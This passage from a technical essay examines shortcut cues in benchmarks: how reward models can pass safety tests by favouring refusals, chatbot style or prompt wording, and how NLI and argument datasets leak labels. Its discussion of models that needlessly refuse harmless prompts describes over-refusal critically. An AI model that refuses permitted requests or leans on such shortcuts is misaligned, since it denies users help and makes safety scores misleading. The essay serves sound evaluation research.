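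The rule becomes much stronger if it also uses phrases that tend to make an alarming word innocent, like "in a book I'm writing". Let $s$ be the share of harmless prompts that such a rule correctly marks as harmless, and $f$ the share of harmful prompts that it wrongly marks as harmless. If every chosen response to a harmful prompt is a refusal, its accuracy is

$$\frac{250\,s + 490\,(1-f)}{740}.$$

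This beats always refusing whenever $s$ is more than about twice $f$. With $s = 0.6$ and $f = 0.1$ the rule scores 79.9%, and with $s = 0.8$ and $f = 0.05$ it scores 89.9%, about the same as ArmoRM. These rates are invented, and a word list may never reach the second pair of rates. The AUC wouldn't show that the rule depends on particular phrases, because the rule does give harmful and harmless prompts different scores. Only new prompts that use the same phrases with the opposite label would show this, such as a harmful request that claims to be for a novel.

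The prompt's origin is another possible cue. All the harmless prompts come from XSTest, so a rule could prefer compliance for anything written in XSTest's style and refusal for everything else. It would get 586 pairs right, 96 more than always refusing. The subset scores would reveal this rule too, since it would get every harmful XSTest prompt wrong.

All of these rules do well because, when one response refuses and the other complies, a reward model only has to recognise the refusal and sort the prompt into one of two groups. It never has to compare a helpful answer with one that is also helpful but includes a dangerous detail, or a curt refusal with a considerate one, as it would when choosing among a chatbot's candidate answers.

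### Cues from the author of a response

In the Dangerous and Offensive subsets, GPT-3.5 wrote every chosen response and Dolphin every rejected one. A model that could recognise either chatbot's style would get all 200 pairs right, even if it could not identify the subject of the responses.

Reward models seem to respond to authorship. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank answers from eight chatbots to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen or Tülu each ranked answers from their own family somewhat higher than the other reward models did, and the pattern remained after Malik and colleagues separated the models by training data. Since Dolphin is a version of Mistral 7B, a reward model built on Mistral might start with a slight preference for the harmful answers. The effect can't be very strong, because RM-Mistral-7B, one such model, preferred the refusal in 81% of the Dangerous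 pairs and 95% of the Offensive ones.

Lambert and colleagues mixed the sources of the XSTest responses to make the subset harder, but the fixed refusal sentence may have introduced a new cue. It appears only where no chatbot refused, which must have been mostly on harmless prompts, where a refusal is the wrong answer. A model that scores detailed refusals high and curt ones low could therefore do well on both kinds of prompt, by preferring GPT-3.5's detailed refusals of dangerous requests and rejecting the one-line refusals of harmless ones. How much this matters depends on how often the sentence occurs in each subset, which anyone with the dataset could count.

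Length is better balanced. Reward models tend to favour long responses, so Lambert and colleagues designed RewardBench to have chosen responses that are about as long as the rejected ones or shorter. This stops a preference for length from raising the score, but a preference for brevity could still raise it. In the safety section, the harmless XSTest prompts should limit that effect, because a short refusal is usually the wrong response to them.

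### One right answer among four

Each safety item in RewardBench 2 has one refusal and three compliant responses. Most of the benchmark's prompts are new questions from real users, but Malik and colleagues adapted the safety prompts from CoCoNot, a 2024 dataset about when chatbots should decline a request. They left out categories where people disagree about the right behaviour, such as subjective questions, and checked every item by hand.

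The responses come from twelve chatbots, ranging from Dolphin to GPT-4o, so authorship is a weaker cue than in the original Refusals subsets. It probably still helps, because most recent chatbots correctly declined the requests, and many of the compliant answers therefore had to come from weaker models or from chatbots given extra instructions to make them comply.

The lower chance level of 25% leaves more room for improvement but doesn't weaken the refusal cue. If every item follows the description, the always-refuse rule scores 100%, compared with at most 66% on the original benchmark, because the harmless prompts that counted against it are gone.

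The extra wrong answers also do little to weaken other cues. Suppose that choosing by a cue such as brevity finds the better response in 70% of pairs. If the cue's values follow normal distributions with equal spread, and the three wrong answers vary independently, the same method would find the right answer out of four about 47% of the time. That score is much lower, but it is 22 points above chance, compared with 20 points for pairs.

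The 21 best reward models in Malik and colleagues' main results score between 88% and 97% on safety, but between 35% and 66% on following precise instructions. Developers may have put more work into safety, but a cue that works on every item would also explain why the safety subset is so much easier.

Fan and colleagues measured their safety gains on RewardBench 2. Running their reward models on the 250 harmless XSTest pairs would show whether the models had merely become more favourable to refusals.

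### The same content in different styles

Malik and colleagues describe RM-Bench as using the same pool of prompts as the original RewardBench but altering the style and length of the responses.

If the better and the worse response each come in a plain and an elaborate version with the same content, there are four possible pairings. A model that always picks the more elaborate response gets one pairing right and one wrong, and picks at random in the two where the styles match, so it averages 50%. A model that judges only content gets all four right. The gap between a model's accuracy when the better response is plainer and its accuracy when the better response is more elaborate measures how much style affects its choices.

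Changing the style of a response doesn't affect the always-refuse rule, because an elaborate refusal is still a refusal. It also leaves any cues in the prompts unchanged.

| Cue | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing at all | Wrong in 250 of 740 pairs | Right in every safety item | Unaffected by changes of style |
| Length and formatting | Longer responses have no advantage; shorter ones may | Has to work against three wrong answers | Balanced by pairing different styles |
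| Author of the response | Fully determines the answer in 200 pairs | Spread over twelve chatbots | Depends on how the restyling was done |
| Wording of the prompt | Could separate harmful from harmless prompts | Of no use, since refusing is always right | Same as in RewardBench |

Malik and colleagues also compared the benchmarks on 17 reward models they had trained. Average scores on RM-Bench and the original RewardBench correlated at 0.98. This is weak evidence that controlling style makes little difference, because the models were trained on similar data and three of them had learned from deliberately reversed preferences. A few very bad models like these can produce a high correlation by themselves. The correlation also covers the whole benchmarks, not just the safety items.

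### When the answer alone shows the harm

A more general check for cues in the responses is to train a classifier on the two responses without the prompt and see whether it beats chance on new pairs. This is called a partial-input baseline. Researchers developed the idea on language-inference datasets, where half of an item should not be enough to answer it, so a classifier that succeeds with only half has found an artifact.

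The same conclusion doesn't follow in safety, because some text is harmful whatever the prompt was. Working instructions for making a nerve agent are unacceptable however the question is worded, so a classifier that rejects them without seeing the question may be correctly detecting harm. Liu and colleagues' method of adding answers from other prompts has a related problem, since it discourages reliance on features that don't depend on the prompt, and harm can be one of them.

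This is a strong objection, but it applies only to pairs that contain harmful text. In the 250 harmless XSTest pairs, one response is a helpful answer and the other a needless refusal, so a classifier can't tell them apart by detecting harm. If it does well on these pairs without seeing the prompts, it must be using something else, such as the fixed refusal sentence. It might also be inferring the prompt from the response, since a refusal often repeats what the user asked for.

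For the harmful prompts, separating harm from refusal wording requires edited responses. Suppose a classifier scores each response as

$$aR + bS,$$

where $R$ is 1 if the response contains a refusal phrase and $S$ is 1 if it is safe. In the original pairs the chosen response has both properties and the rejected one has neither. The gap is always $a + b$, and more pairs of the same kind can't reveal how much of it comes from each.

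The solution is to rewrite the chosen response so that it stays safe but no longer refuses. For the request to read a neighbour's email, the new response could explain that secretly reading someone's messages is usually illegal and suggest talking to the neighbour. The gap is now $b$ alone. If the classifier's accuracy falls to 50% on the rewritten pairs, it was relying on the refusal phrase. If its accuracy holds, it was using harm or some other cue that the rewriting didn't change.

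A second edit keeps the style and length of the rejected response but replaces the dangerous steps with harmless ones. A classifier that detects harm should score the edited version much higher than the original, while one that detects Dolphin's style should score the two about the same.

Human labels could also be used to estimate how well a classifier could score without the prompt by recognising harmful responses alone. People would read each rejected response by itself and say whether it would be harmful no matter who had asked for it. If they say so for a share $h$, a classifier that recognises all of these and guesses on the rest scores $h + (1-h)/2$. With $h = 0.6$ that is 80%, so a classifier that scored 95% would have to be using other cues as well.

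### Preference pairs that are too easy to fit

A model can pick up the same cues when developers train it on pairs made in a similar way. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, studied this with direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but the score of a response is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

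where $\pi$ is the chatbot in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy from before the training, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The score is high if the chatbot has become more likely to write that response.

They took six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and gave them the same initial training, half of it on safety data. They then made preference pairs for 10,000 prompts in several ways. In one version, the model being trained wrote several responses, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. In another, GPT-4o wrote the chosen response and the model being trained wrote the rejected one. Other versions replaced GPT-4o with larger open models, or used a reward model to choose from the responses of up to eleven models.

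The choice of method hardly mattered with general prompts but mattered a great deal with prompts from a safety dataset. After training on general prompts, Llama 3.1 8B averaged between 0.56 and 0.58 on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, whichever pairs it had trained on. To test the chatbots trained on safety prompts, Wang and colleagues gave them harmful instructions from AdvBench and had GPT-4o rate the harmfulness of 100 responses from 1 to 5. Chatbots trained only on their own responses gave the fewest answers with the worst rating. Those trained on responses from a mixed pool gave more, and those trained on a stronger model's responses paired with their own gave the most.

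The training loss suggests why. It fell almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o's responses were the chosen ones, but fell slowly when the chatbot had written both the chosen and the rejected responses. A linear classifier could also separate GPT-4o's responses from the chatbot's by a wide margin. Wang and colleagues conclude that the chatbots learned to tell the two styles apart instead of learning what makes a response safe. Once the loss is near zero, training makes only small changes to the chatbot, so it does little to teach the harder distinction.

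The shortcut explanation is plausible, but it isn't the only one. In the GPT-4o pairs, the label depends on who wrote the response, not on which response is safer. After the initial safety training, a chatbot's own answer may often have been a good refusal, and such a pair could teach it nothing about harm and might even discourage that refusal. Wang and colleagues' pooled pairs partly address this problem, because a reward model chose the preferred responses and the chatbots trained on them were still less safe than those trained on their own responses. A cleaner test would be to have GPT-4o rewrite both responses in each pair in its own style, and then to repeat the training. Safety should improve if the shortcut explanation is right.

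Like the GPT-4o pairs, RewardBench's Dangerous and Offensive pairs take the chosen response from one chatbot and the rejected response from another. Unlike with the GPT-4o pairs, people checked the harmful responses, so the labels are sound. But the responses are still easier to tell apart by which chatbot wrote them than by whether they are harmful.

### Ten thousand refusals with one label

Refusal wording can become just as closely tied to one label. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) audits the training data for safety classifiers, which are models that decide whether a prompt or response is harmful. In one dataset, WildGuardMix, 10,651 of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts are refusals, and all of these refusals are labeled "unharmful". In a second dataset, GR-Train, 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.58%) are labeled "harmful".

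The individual labels may all be correct, since a plain refusal does no harm. But WildGuardMix has no example showing that refusing and being harmless are different properties, even though a response can decline a request and still contain harmful material. Feng and colleagues note that developers usually make such data by getting unharmful responses from safety-trained chatbots and harmful ones from chatbots without that training. Lambert and colleagues used much the same method for the Refusals subsets.

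Aegis2, another training set for safety classifiers, includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses. Some of these refuse, but many explain the possible harm, offer a different kind of help or steer the conversation to a safer topic, so refusal wording is a less reliable guide to the label. Feng and colleagues found that classifiers trained on Aegis2 data were less easily misled by refusal wording than those trained on WildGuardMix or GR-Train. The classifiers also differed in other ways, including their backbones, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from the added responses.

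## Inference datasets that can be answered from half the input

Researchers developed partial-input baselines for natural language inference. In this task, a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis (makes it true), contradicts it or leaves it open (neutral). For example, "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch" and is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick".

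On the two best-known inference datasets, a simple classifier given only the hypothesis, which shouldn't reveal the label by itself, was right more than half the time. Guessing would have been right about a third of the time.

### How crowd workers wrote the pairs

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a set of 570,152 sentence pairs. About 2,500 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, read photo captions without seeing the photos. For each caption, they wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Their instructions used the two dogs and the three sentences above as the example.

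The labels are mostly sound. Four more people labelled about a tenth of the pairs, and for 98% of these at least three of the five labels agreed. The problem comes from how people write when they have to invent many such sentences quickly. An easy way to contradict a caption is to negate it or say that everyone in it is asleep. Writers can add a reason or a detail to get a sentence that might be true, or make the caption vaguer to get one that must be true.

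MultiNLI (MNLI) applies the same method to fiction, letters, telephone calls and other kinds of English. Ravuru and Srivastava found the pattern with "always" and "never" in this dataset.

### Guessing the label from the hypothesis

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses only single words and adjacent word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) did the same with a neural network on ten datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent on the test sets, except for the neural network's MultiNLI figures, which come from the development set.

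| Dataset | Always the commonest label | fastText | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MultiNLI, other kinds of text | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

Some words in a hypothesis nearly determine its label. In the SNLI hypotheses that Poliak and colleagues counted, all 52 uses of "Nobody" were in contradictions, as were 88% of the uses of "sleeping" and 84% of the uses of "cat". The figure for "cat" is probably so high because many of the photographs show dogs. "Because" appeared mostly in neutral hypotheses and "instrument" mostly in entailed ones. Gururangan and colleagues trace some of these patterns to the instructions given to the people who wrote the hypotheses. The example in those instructions used "animals" and "outdoors" in the true sentence and a purpose, "to catch a stick", in the uncertain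 one. Length is also a cue, since the median neutral hypothesis had nine words, while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer.

The neural network did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets, but not always because of artifacts. One dataset has hypotheses like "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", and the network got 86.6% right without the premises, more than any earlier model had with them. Many of these items can be answered just by knowing that people are sentient and campaigns aren't. In another dataset, automatic word replacement had produced false hypotheses such as "That is the road the system works". Their bad grammar often gave away the label, which is an artifact in the narrow sense.

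### Setting the easy items aside

Gururangan and colleagues then divided each test set into easy items, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard items, which it hadn't. Three leading models that read both sentences scored 92% to 93% on SNLI's easy items but only 69% to 73% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI, the best of them scored 87.6% on easy items and 64.1% on hard ones. The researchers conclude that the models relied heavily on artifacts.

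This is probably partly right, but the split exaggerates it. A model that used the hypothesis exactly as fastText did would get every hard item wrong, so these models must have relied considerably on the premise. Pairs with doubtful labels are also likely to be among the hard items, where they lower every model's score.

The wording of the hard items can also be misleading. If fastText labels every hypothesis containing "no" as a contradiction, "no" appears among the hard items only in entailed and neutral pairs. Gururangan and colleagues point out that this creates a new artifact, so training only on hard items could teach a model the opposite shortcut.

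### Three heuristics about word overlap

A more direct test of whether a model uses a shortcut is to specify the shortcut in advance and write items for which it gives the wrong answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) did this for shortcuts that involve both sentences, which a hypothesis-only classifier can't detect. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models choose entailment whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. MultiNLI's training data encourages this, with 2,158 pairs that support the rule and only 261 that contradict it. In about half of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle them with a second simple rule.

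Their test set, HANS, covers this rule and two narrower versions of it. For each of the three, they wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose nouns that could plausibly be either the subject or the object of the verbs, so that a model couldn't find the answer from how plausible each sentence was. HANS combines contradiction and neutral into one label, "non-entailment", so chance accuracy is 50%.

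BERT, a pretrained language model from Google that was among the best at the time, scored 84% on MultiNLI after training on it. The table gives its accuracy on HANS in percent.

| The model assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis that | Example where this fails | Heuristic right | Heuristic wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95 | 16 |
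| is an unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99 | 4 |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98 | 16 |

Three older kinds of model scored at most 11% on every group of items where the heuristic fails. A model that couldn't parse the sentences might have guessed and scored near 50%, but these models scored far lower because they consistently chose the answer that the heuristic predicts. The items were not too hard for people, since crowd workers got 76% right overall, with almost the same accuracy on both labels, and three linguists averaged 97%.

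### Counterexamples and later models

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the MultiNLI training data, increasing its size by about 8%. After retraining, BERT scored 100% on all six groups of HANS items, and its MultiNLI accuracy rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. BERT could evidently learn the distinctions, but fitting the MultiNLI data alone had rarely required them.

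BERT might only have memorized the templates, so the researchers repeated the training with some templates left out. BERT still improved on some of the omitted templates. Its accuracy on pairs like "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" / "The lawyer saw the banker" rose from 22% to 98%. But its accuracy on pairs like "The authors were supported by the tourists" / "The tourists supported the authors" fell from 100% to 0% when every added example with a passive premise was labeled non-entailment, apparently because BERT had learned a new shortcut in place of the old one.

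Larger models did better without any added pairs. Joshi, Pan and He (2022) found in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that RoBERTa-large, a bigger successor to BERT, scored 56.2% on the HANS items where the heuristics fail, against 12.9% for a small BERT. On MultiNLI's own non-entailment pairs with high word overlap, RoBERTa-large scored 93.6% and the small BERT scored 82.5%. BERT's low score on HANS therefore came partly from sentence structures that are rare in MultiNLI, and it overstates how much the overlap shortcut hurt BERT on ordinary text.

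Changing the training method can also help. Ravuru and Srivastava trained a small BERT to rely less on shortcuts their method had found. Its accuracy on HANS items where the word-overlap shortcut fails rose from 9.5% to 54.3%, while its MultiNLI accuracy fell by less than one point, though results varied widely across three runs. Ordinary training on MultiNLI can still produce models that rely on shortcuts. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), models trained this way answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS items, although that is the right answer for only half of them.

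Current chatbots usually do the task without being trained on these datasets. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) compares three chatbots with a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI by deleting every noun and measuring how much of each model's above-chance accuracy remains. RoBERTa kept 72%, while GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Large 3 kept 56%, 49% and 36%. This suggests that the chatbots depended more on what the sentences were about. On RTE, a much smaller inference dataset, RoBERTa kept only 19% and GPT-4o kept 48%. The share of accuracy a model keeps evidently depends on the dataset as well as the model, and the HANS scores of 2019 are weak evidence about today's systems.

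### What a high score on half the input proves

The success of a hypothesis-only classifier shows that the dataset contains a shortcut, but the model being evaluated, which reads both sentences, may not use it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to teaching a person. Someone who sees only half of each question has to learn the giveaways, while someone who sees the whole question may learn the task properly.

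They tested this on SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only or simple word-based model had labelled correctly, rewriting each premise so that the same hypothesis needed a different label. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise that puts her in a lush green field, so they changed the premise to put her in the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would keep its old answer. RoBERTa gave the new correct answer for 76% to 90% of the pairs in five of the six kinds of label change, but for only 42% when a neutral hypothesis became entailed.

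RoBERTa clearly used the premise, but the 42% makes the paper's title look too strong. Neutral hypotheses tend to contain invented details, and the model may have learned to associate such details with the neutral label regardless of the premise. It may also just be hard to write a premise that makes an invented detail certain.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated this kind of test. They kept the hypothesis and replaced the premise with one from a random other pair, which almost always makes the right label neutral. A model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should then change its answer, and the share of answers that change measures how much the model attends to the premise. Across ten datasets, reliance on shortcuts depended mainly on the data.

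They also found that giving GPT-3 more worked examples in its prompt raised its accuracy but made its answers depend less on the swapped part of the input, which the task requires it to use. A model's safety score could likewise rise while its answers depend less on something the task requires.

Random swapping doesn't carry over directly to pairwise safety tests, because with a random prompt both responses would usually be off topic and neither would clearly be better. Someone has to rewrite the prompt so that the other response becomes the right one, as Srikanth and Rudinger did with premises.

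The same distinction applies to AI judges that look for the mistake in a record of another AI system's work. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests these judges by moving a single cue within the record and leaving the mistake where it was, so any change in a judge's answer must come from the cue.

### What a low score leaves open

A partial-input baseline that does no better than chance doesn't show that a dataset is free of artifacts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this by adding a meaningless code word to each sentence of SNLI's pairs. The premise got A, C or E, the hypothesis got B, D or F, and the combination determined the label:

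| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| Premise has C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| Premise has E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and column contains each label once, so neither code word alone helps predict the label. A model that sees both can score 100% without understanding either sentence.

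Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber found a milder case in the real SNLI. A BERT classifier got 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it was also given the last noun of the premise, so with one extra word it solved 15% of the items that had seemed to need the whole premise. For example, it wrongly labelled "The young boy is crying" as entailment, but correctly chose contradiction when given the word "camera". They call this an artifact because the noun looks useless to a person. The classifier could also be making a sensible guess, since people facing a camera tend to smile, but it would still be answering without the rest of the premise.

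A safety test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts could have the same weakness. The responses alone might not show when refusing is right, but a rule that also used phrases in the prompt could still score well.

A partial-input score also means little without the full-input score. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced pairs that people had written to fool existing models. On its second round, RoBERTa scored 43.3% with both sentences and 42.6% with only the hypothesis. The hypothesis-only score is low, but adding the premise raised it by only 0.7 points.

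### Should any single word predict the label?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a strict standard for datasets that are meant to test language understanding. No single feature, such as the presence of a word, should carry any information about the label. If $x_i$ is a feature, $y$ a label and $|Y|$ the number of possible labels, the requirement is

$$P(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{|Y|} \quad \text{for every feature and label.}$$

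Even the word "amazing" shouldn't predict a positive film review on its own, because a competent reader knows that it can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. Under this standard, every correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious.

They also model how writers' habits break the rule. Suppose there are two labels and a word starts out equally common with both, but writers discard a share $r$ of the examples that combine it with the second label. For every example with the first label, $1-r$ examples with the second remain, so the first label's share is

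$$\frac{1}{1+(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

If writers discard half, the share is 67%. Collecting more data from the same writers makes the imbalance easier to detect but doesn't reduce it.

To find such imbalances, they compare the share $\hat p$ of a word's $n$ appearances that go with a label to the share $p_0$ expected by chance, which is a third in SNLI:

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

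The threshold for $z$ is high because the test covers 28,000 words. At that threshold, a word that appears 100 times counts as an artifact if about 57% of its appearances go with one label, while a word that appears 10,000 times needs only about 36%. The test therefore flags many common words with slight imbalances, including "for", "to" and "there".

These slight imbalances seem to affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave single words as input to a model trained on SNLI. Words with the strongest statistical link to a label raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 points more, on average, than words with the weakest link. They acknowledge that a model may treat a word differently in a real sentence.

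Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that balancing single words doesn't go far enough and balancing everything goes too far. In their example, "very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are labelled negative. Each word appears once with each label, yet a model can memorize the pairs and then fail on "not very good". Balancing the pairs too would leave nothing to learn. They also argue that models should have default expectations, such as that people are happy to receive a gift, even though these are sometimes wrong.

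Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the standard treats different kinds of correlation alike. If reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will predict a positive review. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" leaves the review positive, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" makes it negative. Only the correlation with "pizza" is an artifact worth removing, and telling the two apart takes knowledge of the subject as well as statistics.

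Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about negation, the best-known cue to the label in SNLI. "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise that it compounds over time, and removing "not" removes the contradiction. A good model has to use the word, and goes wrong only if it treats the word as sufficient evidence of a contradiction.

Part of this disagreement is about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful for sorting reviews and object to it only in a test of understanding. But their standard seems stricter than necessary even for a test. In a safety pair, the length of a response and the name of the chatbot that wrote it can usually change without affecting which response is better, so a test should balance them. Refusal is more like negation, because a good reward model has to take it into account but shouldn't rely on it alone.

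## The argument comprehension test and contrast sets

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task is closer in form to a pairwise safety test than the inference datasets are, because a model has to pick the better of two texts. Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017), in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, built it from readers' comments on New York Times debates. Each of the 1,970 items gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants, which are unstated assumptions that could connect the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do, which would make the reason support the opposite claim.

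The 173 people who answered a sample of the test items averaged 79.8%, and those with extensive training in reasoning averaged 90.9%. Habernal and colleagues' best model reached 56%. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, trained BERT on the task 20 times. The best run scored 77%, the median was 71%, and five runs failed to learn the task. Much like a reward model, BERT scored each warrant separately alongside the claim and reason, then turned the two scores into a probability with a formula equivalent to Bradley-Terry.

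### Cues in the warrants

Niven and Kao doubted that BERT could have learned enough about monopolies and search engines from 1,210 training items, so they looked for words that gave the answer away. They describe each word by its coverage, the share of items in which it appears in only one of the two warrants, and its productivity, the share of those items in which that warrant is the right one. The strongest single word was "not":

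| Items | Coverage of "not" (%) | Productivity of "not" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 66 | 65 |
| Validation | 44 | 62 |
| Test | 77 | 52 |
| All | 64 | 61 |

A rule that picks the warrant with "not", and guesses when "not" doesn't decide the matter, has an accuracy of

$$\text{coverage} \times \text{productivity} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{coverage}).$$

That is 60% on the training items but under 52% on the test items, so "not" alone can't explain BERT's score. Niven and Kao found many weaker cues, including "is", "do" and "are". Better evidence comes from a partial-input baseline, in which BERT trained on the warrants alone, without the claim or the reason, reached 71% in its best run.

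The cues probably come from how the warrants were written. Crowd workers wrote the wrong warrant first, and other workers changed it as little as possible to make the right one. Adding or removing "not" is an easy way to do that. Habernal and colleagues had noticed that such rewriting might make a sentence less fluent. One of their baselines picked the warrant to which a language model assigned the lower probability. It scored 62% on the validation items but only 50% on the test items.

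Adding the reason to the warrants raised BERT's best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. Niven and Kao add these gains to the 71% and conclude that cues explain the whole 77%. This sum is weak evidence because it uses the best of 20 runs for each score, and the median run got worse when the reason was added. A model that sees only the warrants might also be using knowledge of the world to pick the true one, without understanding the argument. For example, it might know that other search engines don't redirect to Google.

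### A mirrored copy of every item

Niven and Kao's second test deals with both problems. They added a copy of each item with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant the right one. Slightly reworded, the Google item and its copy look like this:

| | Original item | Mirrored item |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google is not a monopoly that does harm | Google is a monopoly that does harm |
| Reason | Nobody has to use Google | Nobody has to use Google |
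| Right warrant | Rival search engines do not send users on to Google | Rival search engines all send users on to Google |
| Wrong warrant | Rival search engines all send users on to Google | Rival search engines do not send users on to Google |

A rule based on the word "not" picks the same warrant both times, so it is right once and wrong once. The same is true of a rule that picks the true warrant, the longer one or the less fluent one. Any rule that ignores the claim scores exactly 50% on the combined set, however many cues it uses.

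BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50.4% on the combined set, and its best run reached 53.3%. If a model switches warrants correctly in a share $c$ of the item pairs and in the wrong direction in a share $w$, its accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(c - w).$$

So even in the best run, correct switches outnumbered wrong ones by less than 7% of the pairs. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT learned nothing about argument comprehension. A model that understood the arguments slightly but relied much more on certain words would also score close to 50%, but either way the 77% did not measure comprehension.

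Mirroring doesn't remove cues that involve the claim. In the Google example, the right warrant contains "not" exactly when the claim does, so choosing the warrant that matches the claim in this way gets both versions right. Niven and Kao report that BERT scores above chance if its training data includes mirrored items, and they attribute this to cues shared between claims and warrants.

A safety test can use the same method by keeping both responses and changing the prompt. Take the refusal and the instructions for getting into an email account, and pair them once with a request to read a neighbour's email and once with a request from someone locked out of her own account. With $d(x) = r(x, y_{\text{refuse}}) - r(x, y_{\text{comply}})$ as before, the quantity to look at is

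$$d(x_{\text{harmful}}) - d(x_{\text{harmless}}).$$

A constant bonus for refusals cancels out, as it does in the AUC. So does any other bonus that depends only on the response, such as one for brevity or a particular chatbot's style. The method doesn't work for text that is harmful regardless of the prompt, because no prompt makes it the right answer.

### Small edits by experts

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) turned this kind of test into a general method. A contrast set is a group of items made by slightly editing an existing test item, usually in ways that change the right answer. For instance, a sentence might correctly describe two similar chow dogs as face to face in one of two pictures. Changing "chow dogs" to "cats" makes it false.

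Researchers who knew each dataset well, usually its original authors, made the edits for ten datasets. They did not check which edits fooled a model, because that would have fitted the test to one model's mistakes. For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes.

The score is contrast consistency, the share of groups in which a model gets the original and every edited version right. The table gives results for five of the datasets, in percent. For four of them, researchers who hadn't made the edits also took the tests.

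| Task | Model, original items | Model, edited items | Model, consistency | People, original items | People, edited items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Whether a statement supports a claim (PERSPECTRUM) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Who or what a passage refers to (Quoref) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
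| Applying a passage to a new situation (ROPES) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |
| Counting and arithmetic from a passage (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | not tested | not tested |

A model that relies entirely on a cue the edit leaves in place will have a consistency of zero, because it gives the same answer to items with different labels. But even a model with no shortcut will have lower consistency than accuracy, because it must answer every item in a group correctly. Each group of film reviews has one original and one edit, so if errors on the two were independent, consistency would be 0.938 × 0.842, or 79%. The actual figure is 78%, so there is little sign that this model relied on cues the edits preserved.

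### Revisions by crowd workers

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowd workers revise film reviews to reverse the verdict without making unnecessary changes, which produced 2,440 pairs. For SNLI, the workers revised either the premise or the hypothesis to make each of the other two labels correct in turn. Other workers checked the new labels, and Kaushik and colleagues discarded about 9% of the inference data. Texts revised this way are called counterfactually revised data.

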